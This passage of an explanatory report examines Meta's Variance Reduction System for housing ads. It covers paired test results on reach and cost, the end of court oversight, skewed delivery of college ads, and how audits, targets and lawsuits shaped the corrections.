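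The researchers could not see the true eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS on. This estimate assumes that the VRS works, so it may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the large change in the hair-product ad's delivery does not depend on that assumption. Black users received 60 to 65% of its impressions without the VRS and 43 to 44% with it.

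On average, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people with the VRS on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have affected individual results. The pattern across the 36 pairs is harder to explain by such competition.

In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less often when the system was on, so levelling down did happen. These results apply only partly to housing ads, because the hair-product ad originally favoured Black users and women. The detailed results do not show whether Black users gain views when the system corrects an ad that favours white users, as an apartment ad might.

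The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into a separate $5 campaign for each of the four groups. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The method does not guarantee equal impressions, but the result suggests that the higher cost comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

Meta could use its race estimates to split advertisers' budgets. Each person would then be assigned to a campaign based on their estimated race, which is a more direct use of race than in the VRS. Supporters of colour-blind policy would probably object to it more strongly.

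### After court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gave 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight and regular review. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced whether the system has continued since.

Public information had already become scarce. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the lawsuit lists five reviewer reports, and Guidehouse last updated the fifth in December 2024. Five more reports, at one every four months, would have covered the period to April 2026, but none appears to be public. The prosecutors' separate page of compliance updates dates from January 2025.

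This silence does not show that the reviews stopped or that Meta switched the system off. Meta still has a reason to keep the system, because the Fair Housing Act remains in force and private plaintiffs can sue. It also has reasons to drop the system, which raises advertisers' costs, and the federal government has retreated from disparate impact.

Outsiders could repeat the paired tests to learn whether declaring an ad as housing still changes its audience, since the advertising budget for all 36 pairs was only $1,440. But they could not calculate Meta's overall coverage, which requires totals for every housing ad.

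### Housing ads and college ads

Measurement led to a product change for housing ads, but to no publicly known change for college ads. Researchers showed in 2024 that Meta delivered for-profit college ads to a larger share of Black users than similar ads for public colleges. The settlement does not cover education, and in the later tests, the two university ads still had a variance by race of more than 10% when the VRS was off.

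The difference is not due to a technical limit, since the system brought the variance of the same university ads below 10% in every test when the researchers declared them as housing ads. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, said after the 2022 settlement that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

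The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has sued Meta over college ads in Washington, D.C. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, describes how a local court refused to dismiss it in July 2025. The court held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would be both intentional discrimination and disparate impact under the city's human rights law. Failing to tell users about it could also be a deceptive trade practice. Meta argues that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any differences even out at scale.

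The ruling did not require Meta to change anything, and the plaintiffs still had to prove their allegations. But the case could eventually lead to a remedy for college ads, as the government's lawsuit did for housing ads. A remedy may come only years after an audit, when someone uses the audit in court. The VRS began more than four years after the housing department's complaint and more than six years after ProPublica's first report.

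Job and credit ads help separate the possible causes. Federal law prohibits discrimination in both, and Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) said the company would extend the VRS to them. Meta did so voluntarily, without the settlement's coverage targets or reviewer. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users received 55 to 60% of impressions, much closer to the result without the system than to the 43 to 44% for housing. The variance stayed above 10%.

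This comparison uses only one ad and three audiences, so it cannot establish how well the system works for job and credit ads in general. It does suggest that neither a general ban on discrimination nor the right software is enough. The 2019 settlement supports this, because it required Facebook to change its inputs but the results remained skewed. Housing ads were also subject to a numerical target for results that a court could enforce.

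Nobody can tell from these cases whether the target would have worked without the court, because housing ads were subject to both. The published numbers also influenced what Meta delivered. The company met its targets for impressions, but the number of people reached, which had no target, fell in the tests.

Outside checks also seem to have mattered. Independent researchers measured the skew in college ads, but their work led to no known correction, so evidence alone was not enough. Guidehouse's reviews gave Meta a reason to keep meeting its targets, but Guidehouse received no information on costs and ran no test ads. The finding that the system reduced reach came from researchers independent of both Meta and the settlement.

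Airbnb's booking gap narrowed after it began measuring, so it may be an exception to the need for a court order. But its figures do not show how much of the improvement resulted from the measurement, and no outsider can repeat the study because Airbnb holds the booking records.

In the Meta case, demographic data from the platform became necessary only at the correction stage. ProPublica found the first problem by looking at the options Meta offered advertisers, and academics measured skewed delivery with public voter files, so neither had to ask Meta's users for their race. Correcting the skew required Meta to estimate race, because the VRS has to measure each housing ad's audience while the ad is running. According to Guidehouse, Meta does this without keeping either self-reported or estimated race in its user database.
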